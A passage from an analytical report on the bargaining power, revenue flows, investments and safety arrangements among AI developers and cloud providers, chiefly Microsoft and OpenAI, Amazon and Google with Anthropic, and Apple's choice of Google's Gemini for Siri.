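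If Azure had no spare capacity, Microsoft could not have served the customer, so it would gain 20 from the sale through Amazon. Once OpenAI's payments reach the cap, Microsoft gets nothing more from such sales except through its shares in OpenAI. Since Microsoft now keeps all the revenue from its own sales, each customer it loses to another cloud costs it 30 in this example. Exclusivity would therefore be worth more to Microsoft if the shortage of computing ended.

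| Version | What Microsoft gave | What Microsoft got | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion and computing | Exclusive supply of computing and sale to businesses | Microsoft's licence would not cover it |
| 2023 | A reported $10 billion more, computing, and 20% of its sales of OpenAI's technology | Continued exclusivity, use in its own products, a reported 20% of OpenAI's revenue | Microsoft's licence would not cover it |
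| October 2025 | Support for the restructuring and its right of first refusal on computing | About 27% of OpenAI, $250 billion of Azure orders, a licence to 2032 | Exclusivity and revenue share would end, after a panel confirmed it |
| April 2026 | Exclusivity and access to new research | A non-exclusive licence to 2032, a capped revenue share to 2030, products first on Azure, no more payments to OpenAI | Nothing in the published terms |

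A report of another revision in July 2026 seems to be a mistake. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, wrote on 28 July that the companies had revised their partnership "again", but every term he listed was already in the April announcement. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it filed with American regulators the next day, lists extensions of the partnership only in October 2025 and April 2026.

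### What gave each side leverage

OpenAI's dependence on computing first helped Microsoft and later hurt it. While Microsoft was the only company willing and able to supply enough, it could ask for exclusivity. Once demand grew beyond what Microsoft could build, exclusivity required OpenAI to turn down computing that Microsoft could not replace. In *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings*, Foley (2025) reported that Microsoft's executives expected cloud computing to remain in short supply until at least June 2026.

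By then, OpenAI had other suppliers. In the summer of 2025 it had arranged to run services on Google's cloud, and it had Oracle and SoftBank as partners in Stargate. Its weakness was that it could not easily complete its restructuring without Microsoft.

Microsoft was selling computing to OpenAI, so according to Galbraith's point about strong demand, the shortage should have let Microsoft charge more. Whether it did is unknown, but the shortage clearly made it harder for Microsoft to keep OpenAI from buying computing elsewhere.

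Microsoft also found alternatives to OpenAI. In September 2025, a month before the October deal, it began offering Anthropic's Claude models in its Copilot assistant for Office. In November, it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of Azure computing. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, thought that Microsoft could now pick the best models to offer, while OpenAI had to be good enough to attract cloud providers. His colleague Wes Miller saw the April deal as an admission that neither company still had a clear lead.

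Microsoft has also been training its own models. It released an early version of one, MAI-1, in August 2025. In June 2026, Sweezy (2026) reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that Microsoft now had its own frontier models. Galbraith described retail chains using the same strategy when they set up their own supply. Microsoft's threat to supply itself was weaker while its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI alone. Wired reported that this restriction would have lasted until 2030.

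Microsoft now uses more than one supplier and can move Copilot's work between them, but it still has a good reason to prefer OpenAI. The person who spoke to the Financial Times called Microsoft's access "royalty-free", so Microsoft pays only for the computing when it uses an OpenAI model, while it presumably has to pay Anthropic for Claude. A Microsoft executive told staff in the summer of 2026 to use OpenAI's model by default for their own work, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*.

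Microsoft's own models could matter most when its OpenAI licence ends in 2032. Without them, Microsoft would have to negotiate a new licence with OpenAI or buy more from Anthropic, and either company could charge it more.

### Who depends on whom

Most of the money now flows from OpenAI to Microsoft. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share, according to a company disclosure quoted in Zitron's *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70% Of FY26 AI Revenue*. That was 7.3% of Microsoft's total revenue of $331.8 billion. In the quarter to September 2026, it recorded $10 billion from these arrangements, or nearly 11% of revenue, according to Ámbito.

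Microsoft has not said how much of the $24.1 billion is payment for computing and how much is revenue share, but computing must be the larger part. At a 20% share, OpenAI would have needed sales of about $60 billion in the year to June for the revenue share to reach even half of that total, far more than any public estimate for the period. TechCrunch, citing leaked documents, reported in 2025 that Microsoft received $865.8 million from revenue sharing in the first nine months of that year, after subtracting its own payments to OpenAI.

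OpenAI is a very large customer of Microsoft, perhaps more clearly than Microsoft is a customer of OpenAI. Microsoft wrote in its annual report that no single customer had provided more than 10% of its revenue in any of the last three years. If OpenAI's share of revenue stays where it was in the September quarter, Microsoft won't be able to repeat that statement for fiscal 2027.

Microsoft's AI business depends much more on OpenAI than the company as a whole does. Microsoft told investors that this business had passed an annual run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $37 billion by the quarter to March 2026, up 123%. Bloomberg estimated that actual AI sales for the fiscal year were about $34 billion, which would make OpenAI's share about 70%. Zitron used the $37 billion run rate instead and got about 65%.

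Both calculations assume that Microsoft counts everything it receives from OpenAI as AI revenue. If Microsoft excludes some of that money, such as the revenue share, the proportion is lower. Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry, concludes that Microsoft's wider AI plans have failed, but the numbers would also fit a business whose sales to other customers are growing fast from a small base.

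Microsoft's future cloud sales also depend on OpenAI. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45%, or about $281 billion, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders at the end of 2025. Microsoft is building for this demand. Its annual report lists $329.1 billion of leases, mostly for data centres, that had not yet begun in June 2026, though some depend on conditions. While computing is scarce, Microsoft could sell other customers any capacity that OpenAI did not want. If the shortage ended, Microsoft would find it very hard to refuse a request from OpenAI to delay or reduce its orders.

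OpenAI also has a large running debt to Microsoft, which was $6.0 billion at the end of June and $7.2 billion at the end of September, about two months of billing at the September rate. This isn't unusual between large companies, but it gives Microsoft a direct interest in OpenAI being able to pay.

It is unclear how much Microsoft earns from the partnership. Prior (2026), in the *Foreign Policy Journal*, notes that Microsoft has not disclosed its profit margin on OpenAI's business, and puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about 25%, down from 27%. At the $852 billion valuation quoted in the Irish Times, that stake would be worth around $213 billion. Microsoft's $6.5 billion of net gains on OpenAI in fiscal 2026 came mainly from an accounting adjustment after the restructuring, so they show little about what the partnership earns.

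Losing Azure suddenly would be a serious problem for OpenAI, because Microsoft is still its main cloud provider and other suppliers are also short of computing capacity. Microsoft would lose most of its AI revenue without OpenAI, but less than 10% of its total revenue. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft is probably falling, because it can spread its work over more clouds each year, while the share of Microsoft's revenue that comes from OpenAI is still rising.

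### The UK inquiry into Microsoft's influence

In December 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an inquiry into whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI gave it control of the company. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft had offered him a job, and OpenAI had then reinstated him.

British merger law distinguishes three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, de facto control (deciding in practice what the company does), and legal control. Moving from one level to the next can count as a merger that the CMA may investigate. In March 2025, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy in 2019 but had not since gained de facto control. The CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership as a merger.

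The CMA took into account a January 2025 change that let OpenAI buy computing elsewhere, which reduced its reliance on Microsoft. Its decision concerned only jurisdiction, so it did not decide whether Microsoft's influence harmed customers, and it warned that the decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. In the same month as the change, the US Federal Trade Commission published a staff study of Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's partnerships with AI developers that raised similar concerns, but did not bring a case.

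The finding suggests that Microsoft could have pressed OpenAI on more than price, since a company that can influence another's commercial policy could also ask it for slower releases or outside testing. Microsoft's later concessions have probably weakened that influence, although a quarter of the shares still gives it some.

### Safety: a joint board and a skipped review

Microsoft got a formal role in OpenAI's safety decisions through a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful models before either company released them. This gave Microsoft, a large customer, a say in when OpenAI released its models, and gave OpenAI the same say over Microsoft's releases.

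The best-known failure of this board came from Microsoft's side. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing with an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in late 2022, and that he had heard the board had not approved the test. He said the board learned of it through reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests used OpenAI's models. It later acknowledged that Bing had run small trials with an early version of GPT-4 before the board had reviewed them, and said the board approved them afterwards.

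By the journalist Keach Hagey's account, OpenAI also handled the matter poorly. In an excerpt from her book *The Optimist* (2025), she wrote that Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three contested features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one. The directors learned of the Indian test by chance, from an employee.

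A single episode can't show how the board usually worked, and Microsoft says a predecessor of the board reviewed its GPT-4 launch in early 2023. But the Indian test shows a weakness in relying on a buyer to check its supplier. Microsoft wanted to get ahead of Google in search, so it had as much reason as OpenAI to release early. Its interests have since moved even closer to OpenAI's because it owns part of the company and takes a share of its sales.

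The published terms of 2025 and 2026 contain very little on safety, and neither announcement mentions the Deployment Safety Board. In October 2025, the companies agreed that Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI would come "with appropriate safety guardrails", without saying what these were or who would judge them. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to computing thresholds. OpenAI could release open-weight models if they met certain capability criteria. The companies did not explain these two rules, which might serve safety but might equally protect OpenAI's lead or Microsoft's sales.

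The April 2026 announcement has no safety term. Both announcements are summaries, and the contracts may well contain more, such as security requirements for storing the models. Still, the companies chose to publicise the cloud, licence and revenue terms, which are the ones they reportedly fought over.

The AGI clause was arguably the strongest safety term in the relationship, and it came from OpenAI, the seller. It let the company's non-profit board keep the most powerful system away from a commercial partner. Microsoft used its bargaining power to weaken the clause in 2025 and remove it in 2026. This may not have hurt safety much, since OpenAI could also use the clause to get better commercial terms, and withholding AGI from Microsoft would not have made OpenAI itself more careful.

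The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained the clearest safety commitments of October 2025. They could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring in court because the non-profit had charitable duties under state law. They agreed not to object in return for conditions, including that the non-profit's safety and security committee would keep the power to halt the release of a model. Their leverage came from charity law and did not depend on buying anything from OpenAI.

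## Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic took money and computing power from two rival cloud companies, Amazon and Google, and sells its Claude models through both. Since late 2025 it has had a similar arrangement with Microsoft, which had earlier tied itself to OpenAI and then spent years loosening that contract.

Amazon and Google each rent Anthropic the computing power it uses to train and run Claude, own part of the company, resell Claude to their cloud customers, and sell competing models. Amazon, for example, is Anthropic's supplier when it rents out chips and something like its customer when it resells Claude. Either side can make up for a bad price in one of these dealings with a good price in another, so it is hard to tell which has more bargaining power.

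### Investments and committed spend

Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and had invested $8 billion by early 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Amazon would invest another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, and that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. By October, Amazon had invested $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), which took the figure from Amazon's quarterly report. Some articles still give $13 billion, apparently because they leave out the first $5 billion of the later $20 billion. Amazon will release the remaining $15 billion in instalments as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

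Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic in April 2026 and promised another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Google can tie that $30 billion to revenue. By October Google had invested about $23 billion in all and had $20 billion left to invest, according to *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted by Hindustan Times. In November Google bought $10 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's public offering. That purchase counts towards the $20 billion under the terms Bloomberg describes, so about $10 billion should remain.

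| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested by October 2026 | About $18 billion | About $23 billion | Up to $5 billion promised in 2025 |
| Further money promised, with conditions | Up to $15 billion | $20 billion, half of it used in November | – |
| Anthropic's minimum cloud spending | $110 billion to April 2036 | $114.5 billion to 2033 | $44.9 billion |
| Share of Anthropic's stock after the offering | 14.7% | 13.7% | Not reported |

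Anthropic's minimum spending commitments to the three clouds total $269.4 billion. Reuters reported that Anthropic's non-cancellable computing commitments to all suppliers were $54.6 billion at the end of 2025. If Anthropic spends less than $110 billion with Amazon, it must pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract. Anthropic still calls Amazon its primary cloud provider, although its minimum with Google is larger and covers a shorter period.

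Some of the money that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic surely returns to them as cloud revenue, which is why critics call these deals circular. But the two companies have invested about $51 billion, including Google's November purchase, and Anthropic owes them at least $224.5 billion, so most of the payments will have to come from customers or other investors. By June 2026 Anthropic needed the cloud companies more for their chips than for their money, since it held about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments, according to Muppidi and Hirsch.

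Anthropic (2026) priced its public offering at $83 a share on 18 November. Amazon holds 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) gives close to 11% for Amazon and nearly 10% for Google, because it also counts shares that Anthropic may issue later. Amazon kept some notes that it can exchange for shares, and converting them all would raise its stake to 23.8%, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, a Russian summary of a TechCrunch report. The financing contract caps Amazon at 12%, but Amazon can waive the cap.

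Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $159 billion at the offer price. They carry no votes, and Amazon has no seat or observer on Anthropic's board. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust elects most of the directors.

### One dollar spent on Claude

A bank that rents servers from Amazon can have its software call Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, without opening an account with Anthropic. More than 100,000 customers use Claude this way. In April, Anthropic advertised a fuller version of its developer platform inside Amazon's cloud, with the "same account, same controls, same billing" and no extra contract.

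Anthropic sets the price. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Anthropic describes itself as the "principal" in the sale, the accounting term for the party that sets the price and is responsible for providing the service. Anthropic therefore books the bank's whole dollar as revenue and treats Amazon's cut as a marketing cost. Amazon collects the dollar and keeps its fee. In 2025, Amazon and Google kept an average of about 16 cents of each dollar, a figure Reuters calculated from $351 million of fees on $2.16 billion of sales.

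The clouds' cut may have risen sharply in 2026. Anthropic's payments to channel partners, the companies that help sell Claude, were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of the year than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times. Sales through the three clouds were $7.8 billion, or 48% of $16.3 billion. If the clouds had received all of the channel payments, their cut would have been about 36 cents per dollar of sales. That is an upper limit, because other companies are channel partners too. But if the clouds' cut had stayed at 16 cents, the other partners would have received more than half of the payments.

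Anthropic also has to pay for computing out of the bank's dollar. In the first half of 2026 it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At that rate, about 15 cents of the bank's dollar goes on computing, and Anthropic keeps between 49 and 69 cents for research, staff and profit. If the bank's requests run on Amazon's chips, Amazon is paid both for selling Claude and for running it.

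When a bank buys Claude through Amazon, both Amazon and Anthropic have a relationship with it. Amazon holds the bank's account and payment details. Anthropic may have its own contract with the bank, and it knows enough about its customers to report that nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. A dispute with either company could delay payment to Anthropic even if the bank had paid on time.

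OpenAI has told investors and staff that counting the full amount customers pay through cloud platforms inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions, according to a Reuters report. Anthropic replied that it follows accounting rules. Counting only what Anthropic receives would also make it look less dependent on the clouds, whose share of its revenue would fall from 48% to between 37% and 44%, depending on how much they keep.

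### What the Federal Trade Commission's staff found

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the companies to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and it published its staff's study a year later. The staff found that the cloud companies had received significant equity and rights to a share of the developers' revenue. They had also received some rights to be consulted, to exercise control and to exclude other clouds, though these varied between partnerships. In return for the investment, the developers had promised to spend heavily on the investor's cloud.

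The staff worried that these terms could make it costly for a developer to switch clouds and could give the cloud company confidential technical and business information. They also thought the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers.

Jing, who worked on the FTC inquiry and has written about it for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, calls the spending promises a de facto tie between investment and cloud sales. A cloud company without Amazon's or Microsoft's balance sheet could not make such an offer, even if its service was as good and as cheap. She adds that applications built on Claude or on OpenAI's models may end up on the same clouds as those models.

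Exclusivity has weakened most since the study. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models in April 2026, and Anthropic now sells through all three large clouds. Formal control is also limited, at least at Anthropic, where Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares. But the equity stakes and spending commitments have grown enormously, and so have the fees, because far more of Anthropic's sales now go through the clouds.

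Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is almost a third of what it has promised the three large clouds. Jing's worry that smaller companies will be shut out therefore looks weaker for Anthropic's own purchases, although the shortage of computing power probably helped these companies more than any change in the partnerships.

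### Other clouds, SpaceX and Amazon's deal with OpenAI

Selling through three clouds gives Anthropic an alternative if one of them asks for too much. In an invented example, $100 of Claude sales through Amazon leaves $85 for the two companies to divide after the cost of serving customers. Under the bargaining formula from the first section, they would split this equally, $42.50 each, if Anthropic had no other way to reach these customers and Amazon had no other model to sell them.

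Now suppose half the customers would follow Claude to another cloud or buy from Anthropic directly, and Anthropic would pay no fee on those sales. Anthropic could then earn 42.5 without Amazon, so Amazon's fee would fall to 21.25.

Amazon has also improved its alternatives. In February 2026, two months before its new deal with Anthropic, it agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. Since April, OpenAI has been able to sell all its products through Amazon. That month, Anthropic could still call Claude the only frontier model on all three large clouds, but it was about to lose that advantage. In the example, if Amazon could earn 10 by selling OpenAI's models to the customers who stayed, its fee from Anthropic would rise to 26.25.

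The fee probably didn't fall in 2026, and it may have more than doubled. Anthropic should have been able to push it down, because it had more demand than computing capacity and could have replaced customers it lost at Amazon. One plausible explanation is that the clouds control the computing capacity Anthropic is short of. Anthropic would be reluctant to fight Amazon over a few cents per dollar while waiting for Amazon's chips.

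Buying computing from others should weaken that threat. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia's and AMD's processors. In the spring of 2026 it also turned to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had absorbed his AI company xAI and its Grok models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from SpaceX's share filing that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through 2029. The deal is usually valued at $45 billion, which is three years at that rate. A later headline on the site that published 龙's article gave a figure of up to $84.5 billion, and by October the commitment had grown to up to $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times.

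Anthropic can leave the SpaceX contract more easily than the Amazon one. Muppidi and Hirsch report that the SpaceX lease runs through 2029, but that from 2027 Anthropic can end it with 90 days' notice. At the original rate, those 90 days would cost about $3.75 billion. Leaving Amazon could cost Anthropic whatever remained of the $110 billion. If demand for Claude dropped, Anthropic would therefore probably cut SpaceX first, and threatening to move work away from Amazon would give it little bargaining power until it had spent its minimum there.

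Anthropic can compare offers for capacity above the minimum, but it warned investors that moving its work between providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient. Rival offers therefore don't help it much in a dispute.

SpaceX also competes directly with Anthropic. Jing notes that a computing supplier can learn when a rival trains its models and how it uses its capacity, and could cut service or raise prices at a bad moment. She also describes the opposite risk, that SpaceX will compete less hard because it earns so much from Anthropic. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, the coding tool that some investors think was one of Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025. If they are right, SpaceX now has influence over Anthropic's sales as well as its computing.

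### Do the platforms restrain Anthropic or profit with it?

The cloud companies may restrain Anthropic because they are large, well informed and able to offer other models. A bank using Bedrock, for example, can compare Claude with its rivals under one account. The cloud companies also take a share of what Anthropic earns, and that share seems to be growing.

But the bank doesn't get that money. Anthropic sets the price, and the platform's fee comes out of Anthropic's share. The averages suggest that the fee is a percentage, though the companies have not confirmed this. If so, the platform earns more when Claude costs more. Amazon would then earn less when Anthropic cut its price, unless the cut brought in enough new sales, whereas a reseller that bought Claude wholesale would want a lower wholesale price.

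Amazon's stake in Anthropic adds to what Amazon loses from a price cut. If Amazon's fee is 16 cents per dollar of sales, a one-dollar price cut costs it 16 cents in fees. Anthropic loses the other 84 cents, which costs Amazon about 12 cents more through its 14.7% stake. A bank would gain the whole dollar from the same cut.

Google's position is different because it wants its own Gemini models to win. In April, Claude was outselling Gemini to companies, and Google had formed a "strike team" to catch up in coding, according to The Next Web. If a customer spends a dollar on Claude through Google's cloud and Anthropic pays 15 cents for computing, Google gets a 16-cent fee, and its 13.7% stake in the remaining 69 cents is worth about 9 cents. If the customer spent the dollar on Gemini instead, and Gemini cost as much to run, Google would keep 85 cents. So Google still has a strong reason to compete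 with Anthropic, and that competition can lower prices. But Google would then be restraining Anthropic as a rival seller, while Galbraith's argument was about buyers.

*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) treats Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google with Gemini as coalitions that charge low prices while companies are choosing their models, then rely on switching costs to keep them. The argument rests partly on a prediction that models would stop improving much, which has not come true so far. The coalitions are also less separate now that OpenAI sells through Amazon and Anthropic through Microsoft. Customers still face switching costs, and one that builds on Bedrock may find it easier to change models than to change clouds.

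Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that customers can have many models to choose from while a few companies control the infrastructure all of them run on. On that view, competition between Claude and OpenAI's models on Bedrock restrains Anthropic and OpenAI but not Amazon.

The evidence fits the view that the clouds, especially Amazon, share in Anthropic's profit better than the view that they restrain its prices. Anthropic's margin after serving costs rose from 12% to 85% in a year, while nearly half its sales went through companies that could have pressed for lower prices. Strong demand and cheaper computing explain much of that rise, so it doesn't prove that the clouds chose to go along with high prices, but it suggests that they have not forced prices down to cost. Anthropic and the clouds are mostly dividing the profit, as Stigler expected,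 and the clouds' share seems to be growing.

### Safety conditions and usage rules

Anthropic's announcement of the April deal covers chips, capacity, billing and investment, but doesn't mention any safety test that a new Claude model must pass before Amazon lists it. Cloud companies sometimes test the models they list. When Microsoft added R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to Azure in January 2025, it said R1 had been through safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). But Microsoft gave no pass mark, and a test is a condition for listing only if the platform would reject a model that failed.

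A platform is well placed to ask for more because buyers who negotiate separately tend to leave out an audit that they could easily afford together. Amazon could require one audit on behalf of all its Claude customers and recover the cost through its fee. But it would have little reason to consider the benefit to anyone else, and as a large shareholder in Anthropic it would bear part of the cost of any delay to a release.

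Platforms do set rules for customers. A company that uses Claude through Bedrock must follow both Amazon's acceptable use policy and Anthropic's usage policy, and Amazon automatically checks for breaches of both. Amazon can forbid uses that Anthropic allows, but it can't waive Anthropic's restrictions.

Marciniak calls such terms private governance when they decide matters of social importance and the people affected can't easily negotiate them. He says they can cover permitted research, data retention, access to models and account suspensions, among other things. He thinks the risk is greatest when the service is important and hard to replace, and its decisions are opaque and can't be effectively reviewed. A company that keeps its servers and its AI models in one cloud account could lose both if the platform suspended the account.

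A customer that objects to one of Amazon's rules can buy Claude from Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself. Anthropic's usage policy applies on every cloud, so a customer that objects to one of its rules has to change models.

The same freedom limits what a platform could demand of Anthropic. If Amazon alone refused to list Claude without an outside audit, many customers would buy it elsewhere. Amazon would lose its fee on those sales, and Anthropic would lose much less than if Amazon were its only route to customers. Anthropic would find it much harder to refuse a demand from all three clouds, but they compete with one another, and an agreement on which models to list could break competition law.

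## Large companies: tenders, renewals and switching

A company that uses a model in its own products gains from a lower price, so it has more reason to bargain hard than a cloud platform that takes a percentage of sales. Its success depends largely on whether the provider believes the company could buy elsewhere. The best-documented attempt is Apple's search for a model to run Siri, its voice assistant.

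### Apple's search for a supplier

Apple's own models were not good enough for the Siri it had promised. In mid-2025 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to train custom versions of their models that would run on Apple's servers, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple might ditch internal AI efforts for Siri revamp*, which relays reporting by Mark Gurman of Bloomberg. After several rounds of tests, Apple concluded that Anthropic's technology suited Siri better than Apple's own, but it kept its in-house project going.

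Apple and Anthropic then disagreed over price. Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year, rising sharply each year. According to MacRumors' *New Siri* (2026), Gurman later said on a podcast that the price would have doubled annually and that Anthropic was "holding them over a barrel".

OpenAI, by contrast, dropped out because it was building its own AI device. In the autumn of 2025 it made "a conscious decision" not to become Apple's supplier of custom models, a person close to the company told the Financial Times, in a report summarised by MacRumors' *Apple's Google Gemini Deal Could Be Worth $5 Billion* (2026). PYMNTS's *Apple Considered Anthropic and OpenAI Before Partnering With Google on AI* gives a similar reason, that the two companies were increasingly competitors.

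That left Google, which Apple was planning in November 2025 to pay about $1 billion a year for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), according to Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025). On 12 January 2026 the two companies announced a multi-year agreement. They said in a joint statement (Google, 2026) that the next generation of Apple's own models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology", and that Apple had chosen Google because its technology was the most capable foundation.

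Neither company has published the price. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, declined to give details on an earnings call that month, according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains How Gemini-Powered Siri Will Work* (2026). The Financial Times reported a cloud computing contract worth several billion dollars over time, and Gene Munster, an investor, estimated $5 billion. Both figures are consistent with $1 billion a year over several years.

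Even if Anthropic's fee had started at only $2 billion, doubling it each year would have cost Apple $14 billion over three years, compared with about $3 billion at Google's reported rate. But the reported terms come from unnamed people, Anthropic might have lowered its opening demand, and the two contracts may not have covered the same services.

Apple officially gave capability as its reason for choosing Google and did not mention price. Gurman thought money was at least part of the reason, which seems right because Apple's tests had favoured Anthropic only months earlier. Google's models may have improved since then, so the official reason could also be true.

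Apple's size did not get it a low price from Anthropic. A fee of $2 billion would have equalled 44% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and Anthropic still would not lower its price enough for Apple. A shortage of computing capacity can't fully explain this, because Apple intended to run the model on its own servers. Anthropic may have judged that Apple badly needed a better Siri and would pay a high price for it. If so, it was like the seller in the first section who has to guess what a buyer will pay, asks for the higher price and loses the sale.

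Google had reasons to ask for less. It pays Apple about $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on Apple's devices, so it had a much larger relationship to protect. Supplying Siri would put its technology into a rival's phones. Google could also afford to earn little on the model, which a company that depends on selling models can't do for long.

### Where the models run and who sees the data

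Apple originally wanted to run the outside model on its own servers, in a system called Private Cloud Compute. It introduced the system in 2024 to handle requests too difficult for a phone, and designed it so that nobody, including Apple, could keep users' data. In the January statement, the companies said that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute.

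Weeks later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described Google as Apple's "preferred cloud provider". Mint's *Next-gen Siri to run on Google servers?* pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with Cook's account. Apple settled the question in June 2026 by extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres.

Apple lists five models built in collaboration with Google. Two run on the device, two run on servers with Apple's chips, and the most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Apple uses that last model for complex reasoning and for tasks in which Siri operates other software.

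According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps complete control of the software on these machines. An iPhone will send a request only to a server that can prove it is running software Apple has approved. Apple and Google also use confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data from the machine's operator during processing.

Apple also records all the Google hardware in the system in a ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed. For parts that could leak data if compromised, it requires proof of integrity from at least two independent vendors. It has promised to publish the software and give security researchers access to working machines, so that outsiders can check its privacy claims.

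Google Cloud (2026) confirmed that Google built the platform with Apple to meet Apple's security and transparency goals. AppleInsider had reported in January that Google accepted Apple's privacy rules. Apple gave up its requirement that the model run in Apple's own buildings, but it kept control of the software and got a large supplier to build a system around its rules.

The protections were incomplete at first, and Apple said in June that it would complete them over a summer preview period. In July, Apple began asking users for permission to send text to Google Cloud for a feature that draws shapes, with a promise that their data was "never used for training", according to Mint's *Apple now asks users before sending Apple Intelligence requests to Google Cloud* (2026). That promise is narrower than the one Apple makes for requests inside Private Cloud Compute, which is that the data is not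 stored at all.

### How dependent Apple now is

Olson (2026) argues in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* that Apple risks relying too much on a competitor and giving it leverage. Apple has limited means of replacing Google's work with its own. It spent $12.7 billion on buildings and equipment in fiscal 2025, while Google expected to spend roughly $90 billion in a year, mostly to serve its AI and cloud businesses.

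Apple's executives have played down the company's dependence on Google. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, told reporters that Siri used no models that Google supplies to its customers and did not rely on Google Search for its knowledge. His colleague Amar Subramanya said that Apple had refined four of the five models using Gemini's outputs, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs is called distillation.

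This sounds more independent than the January statement, in which the companies described Apple's models as "based on" Gemini. Apple also trained its models on Google's TPU chips. Apple probably could not have built the models as quickly without Google, but it would not necessarily lose them if the partnership ended.

Apple's rights to use Gemini could therefore matter more than the price. A person with direct knowledge of the deal told The Information that Apple has complete access to Gemini in its own data centres and can use it to produce smaller models (*Apple Can ‘Distill’ Google’s Big Gemini Model*). Ordinary customers receive only a model's answers, and providers' standard terms usually forbid using those answers to build a competing model. If Apple can keep the smaller models after the contract ends, it will have a fallback when it negotiates a renewal. Neither company has said whether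 Apple can keep them.

Apple's own tests give some idea of how good that fallback might be. Graders' satisfaction scores for text were about 10% higher for the model in Google's cloud than for the best model on Apple's servers. The gap may be wider for the difficult tasks that Apple reserves for the larger model.

The agreement is not exclusive, according to a source cited by TechBriefly (2026), and Apple said in January that it would keep its existing ChatGPT feature. Munster doubted that Apple would maintain two large models for long, because running one is cheaper at scale. But Apple built the software that routes each request to a model, so it can change suppliers without making users learn a different product.

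### Renewals in 2026

Most companies have neither Apple's bargaining position nor its engineers. They usually sign yearly contracts, and software sellers treat each renewal as a chance to raise the customer's committed spend. Palazzolo wrote in *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting*, a newsletter from The Information, that she and her colleagues had been hearing many stories of large customers renegotiating these contracts with model developers.

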